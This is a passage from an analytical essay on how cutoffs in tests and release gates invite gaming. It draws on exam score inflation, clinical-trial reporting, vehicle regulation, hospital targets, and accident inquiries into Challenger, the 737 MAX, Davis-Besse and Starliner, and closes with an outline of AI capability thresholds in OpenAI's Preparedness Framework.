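If the sponsor discloses all five results and the official averages them, the standard error shrinks by a factor of √5. This leaves the system 2.24 standard errors short, so it passes only 1.3 per cent of the time. Running five tests therefore makes a false pass far less likely, unless the sponsor hides the failures, which makes it far more likely.

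Reporting the best of several test results overstates performance even without a cutoff. The best of five results is on average 1.16 standard errors above the true value, so a system one standard error short of a requirement will typically appear to slightly exceed it. Repeating a test after a repair is legitimate, because the system's true performance may have changed, but the official needs to know what the engineers changed and how many earlier attempts failed.

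*Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer who can keep testing a job candidate, while a bad candidate can pay to imitate a good one. The need to deter imitation limits how intensively the employer can test. An employer who decides as the evidence comes in either reaches the right answer after a costly delay or decides at once and risks a mistake. An employer who can commit to a plan keeps the test constant throughout, even when nearly certain of the answer. By analogy, an organisation may do better to fix its test programme beforehand than to relax or tighten it as its confidence in the sponsor changes.

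### Measuring bunching

People who cheat rarely admit it, so researchers search the distribution of results for bunching, an excess of results just on the favourable side of a cutoff. They measure bunching by fitting a smooth curve to the results further from the cutoff, using the curve to predict how many should lie near the cutoff, and comparing the prediction with the actual count.

Suppose the pass mark on an exam is 65 and the curve predicts 100 students at each score from 60 to 65. In fact there are 60 students at each score from 60 to 64, and 300 at 65. That is 200 fewer students than predicted below the pass mark and 200 more at it, so markers probably moved about 200 of the 600 students in this range. If the shortfall and the excess did not roughly match, something else might have produced the spike.

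Bunching studies detect only manipulation that clusters around a cutoff. If markers added two points to every exam, the whole distribution would shift but remain smooth. Gaming of cutoffs is therefore much easier to detect in field data than gaming of continuous scores, so the many bunching studies do not show that cutoffs attract more gaming in total.

Bunching can also occur without cheating. Developers who stop working on a system once it passes will produce a spike too, even though their systems are as good as their results suggest.

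### New York's school exams

To graduate from high school, students in New York State had to pass exams in five core subjects. The exams were scored from 0 to 100, and the important cutoffs were 55 and 65. Teachers marked the exams of students at their own school, and state guidelines required them to mark maths and science exams a second time if the score was between 60 and 64.

*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) examined 1.6 million of these exams, taken in New York City between 2004 and 2010. It counted only each student's first attempt in a subject, so that retakes could not create a spike in scores at the cutoffs. Teachers had inflated scores to reach a cutoff on 5.7 per cent of all the exams, and on 43.9 per cent of those close enough for a small change to make the difference. The pattern appeared in every exam subject. Tests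 for younger pupils, which the state marked centrally, also had important cutoffs, but their scores showed no spike.

Inflation was more common where marking was more subjective. The rate was higher in English and social studies, which relied heavily on essays, than in maths and science, which had more multiple-choice questions. An entirely multiple-choice chemistry exam in 2001 still had a clear, though smaller, spike.

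Newspapers exposed the practice in February 2011, and the state then changed the marking in two steps. The table shows the estimated share of exams in the range around 65 whose scores teachers inflated.

| June exams | Marking rules | Schools in the 2012 pilot | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Local marking, rescoring allowed | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011 | Local marking, no rescoring | 17.2% | 13.0% |
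| 2012 | Central marking in pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013 | Central marking everywhere | None detected | None detected |

The gaming disappeared even though the 65-point cutoff and its importance for graduation stayed the same. Much of the drop was due to central marking, since in 2012 inflation almost vanished in the schools that piloted it and barely changed in the others. Dee and colleagues caution that central marking might not have been enough without the earlier ban on rescoring, because no school used it without the ban.

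High stakes for schools do not appear to explain why teachers inflated scores. Teachers inflated 60.0 per cent of exams in the range before the introduction of systems that judged schools by their results, and 42.4 per cent afterwards. Inflation was about as common in schools with good ratings as in schools with bad ones. In a randomised experiment that paid schools for better results, teachers in the paid schools inflated 41.3 per cent of exams in the range, compared with 44.2 per cent in the others.

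Dee and colleagues think many teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing. The stakes for students mattered, since score inflation at 55 declined as that cutoff became less important for graduation, and there was only a little at 75 and 85, which some colleges used. An assessor at a release gate might also round up out of sympathy for a team that has worked on a system for ten years, and removing the assessor's financial interest would not prevent this.

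An inflated score made a student 16.7 percentage points more likely to graduate, but 9.8 points less likely to meet the requirements for a more advanced diploma. After the reforms, most students who narrowly failed retook the exam, and some scored much higher. A false pass would have removed their reason to learn the material, much as it can deprive engineers of the time and money to fix a fault.

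### Clinical trials

Drug companies also face a well-known cutoff, with far more money at stake. A trial result counts as statistically significant if its p-value is below 5 per cent, meaning that a result at least as extreme would occur less than 5 per cent of the time if the drug made no difference. Companies usually need significant results in phase III, the large final trials before approval. Earlier studies of academic journals in several fields had found suspiciously many p-values just below this cutoff.

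*P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results across phases* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) looked for the same spike in 12,621 p-values from 4,977 phase II and phase III trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public US registry. It found no spike just past the cutoff.

In phase III trials by smaller companies, the number of results jumped at the significance cutoff and stayed high beyond it. This suggests that some companies had withheld insignificant results rather than adjusted them to pass it. Less important outcomes from the same kinds of trial showed no meaningful jump.

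Companies also reported a much higher share of significant results in phase III (70.6 per cent) than in phase II (45.7 per cent), whereas the share for universities and government agencies was about 35 per cent in both. One explanation that doesn't involve gaming is that companies drop drugs that do badly in phase II. To test this, Adda and colleagues matched phase II trials to later trials of the same drug for the same condition, and estimated how the phase II results affected the decision to continue.

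| Sponsor | Rise in significant results from phase II to phase III | Part left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest companies | 21.9 points | 3.4 points |
| Smaller companies | 25.8 points | 18.4 points |

The choice of which drugs to continue accounts for almost all of the rise at the largest companies, where the remainder is not statistically significant, but for less than a third at the smaller companies. The calculation assumes that a drug should do about as well in phase III as in a comparable phase II trial. If that assumption were badly wrong, the largest companies would probably also show a large unexplained part. Adda and colleagues suggest that smaller companies have less reputation to lose.

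The absence of a spike is evidence against the view that any important cutoff will attract widespread fudging. Companies run their own trials, but they have to register many of them publicly, and regulators examine the results. Registration makes it harder to run five trials and report only one. The comparison with journals doesn't isolate the effect of registration, because journal editors also select significant results for publication.

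A reporting mistake can produce a misleading spike at the cutoff. Colgate-Palmolive had reported a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results. Adda and colleagues attributed this to such a mistake and excluded the company because its results alone would have produced a substantial spike.

### Heavier cars in Japan

Manufacturers can also respond to a cutoff by changing the product. Japan set fuel-economy targets that fell in steps as a car's weight rose, so a car just below a step could qualify for a noticeably lower target by gaining a little weight.

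Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found that carmakers made cars heavier in response to Japan's weight-based fuel-economy targets. In a 2014 working paper, they reported clear bunching at the weights where the target dropped, and estimated that manufacturers had added an average of 110 kilograms to 10 per cent of Japanese cars. Heavier cars use more fuel, which defeats the purpose of the rule, and are more dangerous to other people on the road. A rough calculation put the cost to society at about $1 billion a year.

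The manufacturers gamed the rule without falsifying anything. Their cars really did weigh more, and they met the fuel-economy standard without the matching improvement in fuel economy. Sponsors can use the same tactic on a release gate whenever the pass mark depends on a category they can influence. If an air force required a success rate of 0.95 for drones above 25 kilograms and 0.85 for lighter ones, it could expect many drones to weigh just under 25 kilograms.

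A smooth schedule would not have removed the incentive to change a car's weight. In Ito and Sallee's theory, that incentive depends on how steeply the target falls as weight rises. The US rules they describe, which use a sloping line based on a car's size, similarly reward larger vehicles. Steps concentrate the response at particular weights, which makes it easy to measure. Only a flat schedule removes this incentive, but some cars can meet a flat standard cheaply and others only at great expense. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, weight-based targets were more efficient than a flat standard unless companies could trade credits for exceeding the flat standard.

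### England's four-hour target

Cutoffs can also produce real improvements. English hospitals came under strong pressure to treat emergency patients within four hours. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) estimated the policy's effects from the bunching of waiting times around the target in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*. They found that affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the emergency department. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital, and mortality fell by 14 per cent.

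Some of this looks like gaming, since a doctor who admits a patient at three hours and fifty minutes may be doing it to stop the clock, and extra admissions take up beds and money. If those admissions had saved the lives, rather than the shorter waits, the target would have worked by accident. The 2019 version of the study used patients' severity and hospital crowding to separate the two explanations, and concluded that the shorter waits were probably responsible. According to a summary on the economics site VoxEU, mortality fell most in the groups of patients whose waits fell most, but did not fall more in groups whose admissions rose more. The summary includes the caveat that these comparisons between groups are not causal.

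The target apparently worked because the easiest way to meet it was also good for patients. Seeing a patient sooner shortens the wait even if the doctor's only motive is to meet the target, whereas adding a point to an essay doesn't teach the student anything. Waiting times and exam scores show similar spikes at the cutoff, so an observer can't judge from bunching alone whether a cutoff is doing harm.

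Suppose a gate requires that a vehicle run for 500 hours between breakdowns, and it currently runs for 480. The developer can reach the cutoff by replacing a weak pump, which improves the vehicle, or by persuading the scorers that two breakdowns were the driver's fault, which raises the score without changing the vehicle. The same cutoff can lead to either result, depending on the price of a pump and the independence of the scorers.

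Gruber and colleagues compared the four-hour target with what would have happened without one, but not with a continuous measure, such as a small penalty for every minute of waiting. Such a penalty might have saved more lives, because a cutoff gives a hospital no reason to hurry once a patient has passed it. It might also have saved fewer, because staff on a crowded ward can act on a simple deadline more easily than on an average. The study is strong evidence that a cutoff can be better than no incentive, but it provides little evidence on whether a cutoff is better than a continuous score.

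### Missile crews and perfect scores

Some US Air Force officers who controlled nuclear missiles gamed a continuous score even though the test had a clear pass mark. Missile officers took monthly tests of their knowledge and needed 90 per cent to pass. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers, some by text message. By the end of the month it had implicated 92 officers, about half of the launch officers at the base, who had either cheated or known about it.

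Deborah Lee James, then Secretary of the Air Force, said the officers had cheated to score 100 per cent rather than to pass. She said they had felt driven to do so because commanders used the scores in deciding whom to promote.

This is what the contractor example predicts when cheating is easy. Suppose 95 of every 100 officers would pass honestly. If commanders looked only at passes and failures, only the other five would gain from a stolen answer. When commanders rank officers by score, everyone who would miss a question has something to gain, including competent officers. Texting an answer takes almost no effort, and an officer whose friends are all scoring 100 may feel that an honest 96 puts them at a disadvantage.

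The Air Force later remedied the gaming by grading the monthly tests pass or fail. This discards some information, since an officer who knows 99 per cent of the procedures is presumably a somewhat better choice than one who knows 91 per cent, but the difference between those scores means little once half the officers have the answers.

The cheating can't be blamed on continuous rewards alone, because the officers were competing for a limited number of promotions. Their reward therefore didn't rise steadily with their score, whereas in Holmström and Milgrom's model it does. If most of an officer's rivals have perfect scores, 100 effectively becomes a cutoff. The officers also took the same test as their colleagues, at their own base, and little stopped them from passing on the answers. Giving each crew different questions might have prevented much of the cheating without changing the scoring.

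### Gaming in engineered systems

The form of the scale alone does not explain these cases. New York eliminated gaming while keeping its cutoff, and the missile crews cheated to get scores well above theirs. Gaming seems to depend at least as much on the consequences of the result, whether the people who run or mark the test are independent, and whether failed attempts are visible. An organisation that replaces levels with a continuous score, but lets the sponsor run the tests and choose which ones to report, should not expect much less gaming.

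Some of the evidence from schools probably carries over to readiness levels. An assessor who decides whether a laboratory chamber counts as a relevant environment has about as much discretion as a teacher marking an essay. Instrument readings, like multiple-choice answers, leave less discretion, though someone still chooses the test conditions and decides which trials were invalid. AI developers have the same discretion when they test their own models for dangerous abilities.

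A false pass has more serious consequences for a launch vehicle than for a student. A launch failure is public, and investigators will look for whoever signed the test report, which should make engineers more careful than teachers. But this deterrent is weak when failures are rare. If an engineer reports a failure probability of 0.001 per mission and the true value is 0.01, the vehicle still has an 82 per cent chance of completing 20 missions without a failure, and the engineer may have retired by the time anyone discovers the error.

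The hospital result applies less easily to spacecraft. Patients' waiting times are simple to record, and reducing them helps patients directly. Nobody can observe a spacecraft's probability of failure, so a cutoff on that probability gives people a reason to change the estimate as well as the spacecraft. Cutoffs on things engineers can count and fix, such as leaking valves, are more like the four-hour target.

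Organisations that build complex systems also have too few results to detect bunching. Suppose that a tenth of systems should score just below a cutoff and a tenth just above it, but sponsors move 40 per cent of the first group into the second. The split near the cutoff then changes from 50–50 to 30–70. Researchers would need about 235 systems, with about 47 near the cutoff, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this change. Dee and colleagues had more than a million exams, while Kamp and Malalla's sample of major Pentagon programmes contained 48.

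Direct checks need far fewer cases. An independent team can rescore the systems that passed narrowly, using the raw test records and without knowing the original results. If sponsors had inflated two in five of these passes and the team could recognise an inflated one, it would have a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one in a sample of ten.

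## What accident inquiries found about the gates

After a public disaster, investigators can read the memos, question the people who signed the forms and work out what each of them knew at the time, which researchers can seldom do. Official inquiries have examined four decisions closely enough to show how a release gate works under pressure. The space shuttle Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX passed gates that relied on categories, while officials argued about numbers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant and on Boeing's Starliner spacecraft.

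### Challenger's missing backup

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had burned through a joint in the right booster rocket. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and the second was meant to hold if the first failed.

NASA sorted the Shuttle's parts by the worst effect of a failure. Criticality 1 meant loss of the crew or vehicle, criticality 2 meant loss of the mission, and criticality 3 covered everything else. An R after the number meant the part had a backup. A separate rule required most subsystems to survive a single failure, so a criticality 1 part without a backup could fly only on a waiver. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) found that engineers used the written case for each waiver to justify the existing design, but put little effort into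 removing the possible failure.

In *An Accident Rooted in History*, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the joint's category over five years. NASA rated the joint 1R in 1980 but acknowledged in the same entry that nobody could verify the backup once the motor reached about 40 per cent of its maximum expected pressure. Above that pressure the joint bent open, and the second ring could lose contact with the metal. After further tests, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center changed the rating to 1 in December 1982.

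The joint's category was correct for three years before the accident, but it had little effect. NASA headquarters approved a waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth Shuttle flight. Two managers told the Commission that the purpose was to let that flight go ahead. The official who signed the waiver denied this. Glynn Lunney, who had managed the Shuttle programme, testified that he still expected two working seals except when manufacturing tolerances added up badly, which was the worst case that the category described. Some documents at Marshall and at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, still listed the joint under its old category, 1R.

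### A constraint that one manager could waive

NASA could impose a launch constraint, which was a stronger tool than the category. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that a primary O-ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and that gas had begun to erode the secondary one. In July Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed such a constraint. By Marshall's definition, this should have stopped launches until engineers had either resolved the problem or found sufficient reason to believe it would not occur on the next flight.

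Mulloy could also waive the constraint, and did so for six flights in a row. He took the constraint to mean that he had to present the latest data at each flight readiness review and show that the damage was still within past experience. Every flight that returned with eroded O-rings added to that experience, so the test became easier to pass as evidence of the problem grew.

The constraint applied to the nozzle joint. Challenger's booster failed at a field joint, which connects main segments of the motor, and the problem report for field joints carried no such constraint. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned his managers in July 1985 that the same sequence in a field joint could kill the crew, because the backup ring there was less likely to seal. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he had not applied the constraint to both joints. He replied that damage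 to a backup ring was new and that they had seen it only in the nozzle joint.

By Challenger's last launch, the constraint was no longer in the tracking system. Marshall had asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months, and Thiokol proposed closing this one while its engineers were still working on a repair. When the Commission asked one of them why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff recorded the problem as closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Mulloy called the entry an error and said he had waived the constraint for this flight too, but the Commission found no record of a waiver.

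NASA's rules required Mulloy to report constraints to the Shuttle programme office, but neither that office nor headquarters knew about this one, so officials above him had no chance to overrule him. The Commission concluded in another chapter of its report, *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, that the waivers had come at the expense of flight safety and that no system had forced every level of management to consider them.

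### The night before the launch

In the last argument before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53°F, the lowest temperature of any previous flight. Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch. A Marshall manager countered that the motor was qualified from 40 to 90°F. Mulloy said this range referred to the propellant's average temperature, which was still within limits. After about half an hour of private discussion, four Thiokol managers reversed the recommendation against their engineers' advice. According to the Commission, the officials in charge of the launch did not hear about the dispute.

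The engineers had some test data to support them. In a laboratory rig that imitated the opening of the joint, an O-ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

The flight record also suggested that temperature affected the O-rings, but the managers plotted only the flights with O-ring damage, which were spread from 53 to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Commission added the flights without damage and found that all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include the four coldest would be about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the investigators drew their dividing line after seeing the results, but anyone at NASA or Thiokol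 could have made the same plot before the launch.

### Where 1 in 100,000 came from

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, reported that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a vehicle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

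IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) traces such figures to NASA's avoidance of numerical risk estimates since the Apollo programme. A contractor had calculated a less than 5 per cent chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back. NASA's head ended the work because he feared that publishing the result would do irreparable harm. NASA later landed crews on six of seven attempts, so the estimate was evidently far too pessimistic. The agency turned to criticality categories and collected little of the data needed for a better estimate.

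NASA still had to produce numbers for the Galileo probe, because it carried plutonium and the White House had to approve its launch. The table includes two contractor studies (by J. H. Wiggins and Teledyne), NASA's own analysis, and an estimate that Feynman got from the range safety officer.

| Estimate | Chance of failure | What it covered | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiggins, 1979–82 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Loss of a Shuttle during launch | Judgement of the committee overseeing the study |
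| Teledyne, 1983 | About 1 in 100 | Boosters | Record of earlier solid-fuel rockets |
| NASA, 1985 | 1 in 100,000 | Fracture of a booster case or joint | A category called "remote" |
| Range safety officer | 1 in 25, or 1 in 50 for mature designs | Solid-fuel rockets generally | 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights |

Wiggins had found that earlier solid-fuel rockets failed between once in 34 and once in 59 launches. The committee overseeing the contract decided that the Shuttle's boosters were better than that and told Wiggins to assume a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each. NASA's figure was based on even less evidence. Its analysts gave the joint a probability level of 2, which a separate table listed as 1 in 100,000. Nobody had measured anything, so the figure was only a category written as a number and should have been given no more weight than the word "remote".

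Twenty-four safe flights could not settle the disagreement either, because even with a 1 in 100 chance of failure on each flight, the Shuttle had a 79 per cent chance of completing them all. Yet Feynman found that officials repeatedly cited earlier flights as proof that the next would be safe. He compared this reasoning to Russian roulette.

Numbers from physical tests could also be misleading. In 1984 engineers calculated that gas could erode an O-ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in the laboratory. Reviewers accepted this margin of about 5 per cent and approved further flights. The nozzle ring that failed in April 1985 had lost 0.171 inches. Managers later said they had a safety factor of three, because erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test. Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the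 rings to erode at all. A bridge does not have a safety factor of three if its normal load cracks a beam a third of the way through.

He found that the rules for the main engines had loosened in the same way. Originally, two sample engines had to run for twice the certified time without failing. For one set of turbine blades, NASA ended up with a limit of 1,375 seconds, a running time at which inspectors had already found a crack. Some in the programme then argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure. The limit was still a number, but changing the definition of failure made it easier to meet.

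### The Shuttle's risk, recalculated

Twenty-five years after the accident, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used a modern probabilistic risk assessment and three decades of flight experience to estimate how dangerous the early flights had been. Such an assessment calculates the probability of an accident from the failure probabilities of parts and the sequences of events that link them. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and then it fell in steps, mostly after accidents.

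*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reproduces some of the Shuttle risk estimates. The first flight had an estimated 1 in 12 chance of killing its crew, and a later estimate in the series is 1 in 10. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40 per cent. The risk rose by about 80 per cent in the late 1990s, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank and more debris began to strike the orbiter. A piece of foam destroyed Columbia in 2003. NASA had certified the Shuttle as ready many times by then, but certification based on the old foam provided little evidence about the safety of the new foam.

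With a 1 in 10 risk of loss per flight, the Shuttle would have had only an 8 per cent chance of surviving its first 24 missions. Either NASA was lucky or the recalculated figure is somewhat high, which is possible because the model depends on judgements about accidents that didn't happen. Even so, the engineers' 1 in 100 now looks optimistic, and the managers' figure is wrong by a factor of thousands.

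A careful assessment in 1986 would have come much closer to the true risk but still understated it. Benjamin and colleagues removed from the model what NASA learned from the two accidents, and estimated that the true risk just before Challenger was about five times what a detailed assessment would then have shown. If the true risk was 1 in 10, the assessment would have given about 1 in 50. They found similar gaps for other systems. Early Atlas rockets were about three times as likely to fail as their known risks implied, and the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets about ten times as likely. The early Delta rocket had almost no gap because its designers had replaced the unreliable parts of its predecessor, Thor.

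They therefore recommend a margin for risks that nobody has yet recognised. If a programme must keep the chance of losing a crew below 1 in 270, and experience suggests that the actual risk is five times the calculated risk, the calculated risk should be below 1 in 1,350. More trials of the known failures will not reduce this margin, as they would a margin for measurement error. It should be larger for a new design than for one made of parts with a long record.

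### The 737 MAX and the word "major"

Boeing added a flight-control function called MCAS to the 737 MAX to make it handle like earlier 737s. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. A false reading from a single sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

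Aircraft certification assigns each possible malfunction a hazard category, which determines how unlikely the malfunction has to be:

| Category | Effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Noticeably smaller safety margins or heavier crew workload | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, with possible serious injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Probable loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion, and no single failure may cause it |

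Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major. According to the 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, this rating meant that Boeing did not have to do the detailed failure analysis and fault trees required for a hazardous or catastrophic rating, and that MCAS could rely on one sensor. The investigators concluded that a more severe rating should have ruled out that design.

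The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that a crew would recognise the malfunction and counteract it within seconds. Boeing tested the tail movement in a simulator, but not the false sensor reading that would also set off several other warnings. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure revealed in its 2020 report on the aircraft that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not report this to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

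Boeing then changed the design, but the category stayed the same. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and increased the tail movement in each activation from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a 2019 panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. Different FAA teams received fragments of information, and the certification documents were not kept up to date with the changes.

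Boeing chose the hazard category first, and that category determined how much analysis followed, so the mistaken rating removed the work most likely to correct it. Readiness levels are less prone to this problem because engineers assign them after testing the technology. It could be safer to start with a severe provisional rating and require the manufacturer to produce evidence to lower it, though this would mean more analysis of functions that turn out to be harmless.

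A numerical risk estimate didn't lead the FAA to ground the aircraft either. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet without a fix. The House committee criticised the agency for letting it fly while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after the analysis.

### Davis-Besse and seven more weeks

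In 2001 inspectors at a US reactor found cracks around the metal nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. A nozzle that broke off could let cooling water escape quickly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy wanted to delay the inspection at its Davis-Besse plant in Ohio until it refuelled the reactor in the spring.

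Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, but the agency compromised and let it run until 16 February 2002, partly because of a probabilistic risk assessment. In March workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a pineapple through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water.

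GAO reviewed the decision in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) and found that the NRC had no guidance on when to shut down a plant, so the agency used its guidance for licence changes instead. It did not always follow that guidance and seldom recorded how it had applied it. GAO concluded that the risk estimate was flawed and too low. Yet even this low estimate was above the level that the NRC generally accepted. A more accurate estimate might not have changed the decision, since the agency had already set aside that cutoff.

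The short delay probably made the risk easier to accept. Suppose a fault raises the frequency of core damage by 5 in 100,000 per year. Over the 47 days from 31 December to 16 February, it adds only about 6 in a million to the probability of core damage. The same reasoning would have supported another 47 days, so a limit on the annual rate is harder to weaken than a limit on the risk added by each extension.

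The assessment also concerned cracked nozzles and did not include a hole in the lid. The NRC's inspectors had seen boric acid deposits at the plant but hadn't recognised their importance. In 2004 the NRC estimated a chance of about 6 in 1,000 that the plant's condition would have led to core damage within a year. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that its employees had knowingly given the NRC false information while arguing for the delay.

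The borrowed guidance included a numerical test, that any increase in risk be small, but it also called for compliance with existing regulations, several layers of protection and adequate safety margins. Davis-Besse's licence allowed no leakage through the reactor's pressure boundary, and a cracked nozzle was likely to leak. Enforcing that fixed limit would not have required estimating a probability. The NRC disagreed with GAO's recommendation to write specific guidance for shutdown decisions.

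### Colour bands for nuclear plants

The NRC uses a more orderly combination of numbers and categories when its inspectors find a fault at an operating plant. Analysts estimate how much the fault has raised the annual frequency of core damage, and the result determines a colour:

| Colour | Increase in core-damage frequency per year |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in a million |
| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
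| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

A plant with only green findings gets the normal programme of inspections. More serious colours, or several findings together, lead to extra inspections and meetings with senior officials, and eventually the NRC can order a shutdown. Each boundary is ten times the one before, so an error of 20 or 30 per cent rarely changes the colour. This wide spacing suits the estimates, which are often uncertain by a factor of several.

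The arrangement is a hybrid gate because a low risk estimate can't excuse a breach of the licence conditions, such as a forbidden leak. Officials also keep the estimate behind each colour, so they can tell whether a white finding is near the top or bottom of its band. The boundaries still give operators the usual incentive to dispute an estimate slightly above 1 in a million. These disputes are about the analysts' assumptions, which makes them harder for outsiders to follow.

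The NRC's colour ratings cover only the faults that inspectors find. GAO noted that the NRC had inspected and questioned Davis-Besse less before 2002 because it regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer. The NRC gave the corroded reactor lid a red finding in 2003, after the danger had passed.

### Starliner's thrusters

Starliner carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station in June 2024. Five of its 28 small manoeuvring thrusters failed during the approach, and helium leaked from the system that pressurises the fuel. The crew docked after controllers recovered four of the thrusters. NASA then had to decide whether the two astronauts should return in the same spacecraft.

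NASA required the chance of losing the crew on such missions to be no higher than 1 in 270. To apply this limit, engineers needed to know how likely the thrusters were to fail again on the way down. Ground tests suggested that heat had made a Teflon seal swell and restrict the flow of propellant. But in a test firing in orbit, 27 of the 28 thrusters worked close to normally, and engineers could not fully explain why they had recovered. Boeing considered the tests sufficient evidence for a safe return with the crew, but NASA's specialists could not agree on a model of the fault that would predict how the thrusters would behave under heavy use during the return.

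In August NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty. Steve Stich, who managed the agency's commercial crew programme, said there was too much uncertainty in predicting the thrusters' performance. NASA treated missing evidence as a reason to stop, as a readiness gate does with an untested technology. The decision can also be justified numerically, since equally plausible risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20 average about 1 in 39, far worse than 1 in 270.

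Stopping unnecessarily would also have done unusually little harm, because the astronauts could stay on the station and return in a SpaceX capsule, which they did in March 2025. Without that option, NASA would have had to weigh the uncertain risk from the thrusters against the dangers of keeping the crew in orbit, and a rule to stop whenever the risk was unclear would not have settled the choice.

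Starliner landed safely in September 2024. The safe landing doesn't show that NASA was too cautious, since a spacecraft with a 1 in 20 chance of disaster would still land safely 19 times in 20. In February 2026 NASA released an investigation report and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The report attributed the mishap to a combination of hardware failures, gaps in the testing that qualified the thrusters, and poor leadership. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said that inquiries into thruster faults on the earlier uncrewed flights had often stopped before finding the cause. The decision to launch a crew at all may therefore have been the more troubling gate decision.

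### Failures without a comparison group

Investigators study decisions that ended badly, so their reports can't show how often a gate works. NASA waived the launch constraint for six flights that returned safely, and nobody would have examined those waivers if the seventh had returned too. Manufacturers have also correctly rated many aircraft malfunctions as major. Researchers would need to study the uneventful cases as well to learn whether waivers or low hazard ratings predict accidents well.

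Knowing the outcome also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Before January 1986, the people reading the O-ring memos also had to attend to other problems on a vehicle full of critical parts. John Shannon, a later manager of the Shuttle programme, defended the early risk estimates on these grounds in an interview reposted by collectSPACE, saying "there was no way to know at the time". He is right about the exact figure, but three years before the accident the Teledyne study had pointed to a booster failure rate of around 1 in 100, using records NASA already had.

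An organisation could reduce both problems by having reviewers assess a random sample of its past decisions, including successful ones, without telling them the outcomes. If the reviewers found faults in the paperwork as often for safe flights as for failed ones, those faults would explain little about why systems fail.

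## The record of AI releases gated by capability levels

AI developers publish many of their release decisions whether or not anything goes wrong, so this record is less biased towards disasters than accident inquiries are. But it covers only a few years, and the developers wrote most of it themselves.

### From threat to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the usual steps, starting with a threat model that describes how an AI system could lead to severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research that improves AI itself. It describes two capability thresholds for each, High and Critical.

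In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit valuable software flaws. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

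OpenAI runs automated tests and sets in advance the score on each one that suggests a model may have reached a capability threshold. Testers are supposed to use the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because users may later find better methods. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the scores, can ask for deeper tests, and decides on the level by "holistic judgment" rather than by the scores alone.

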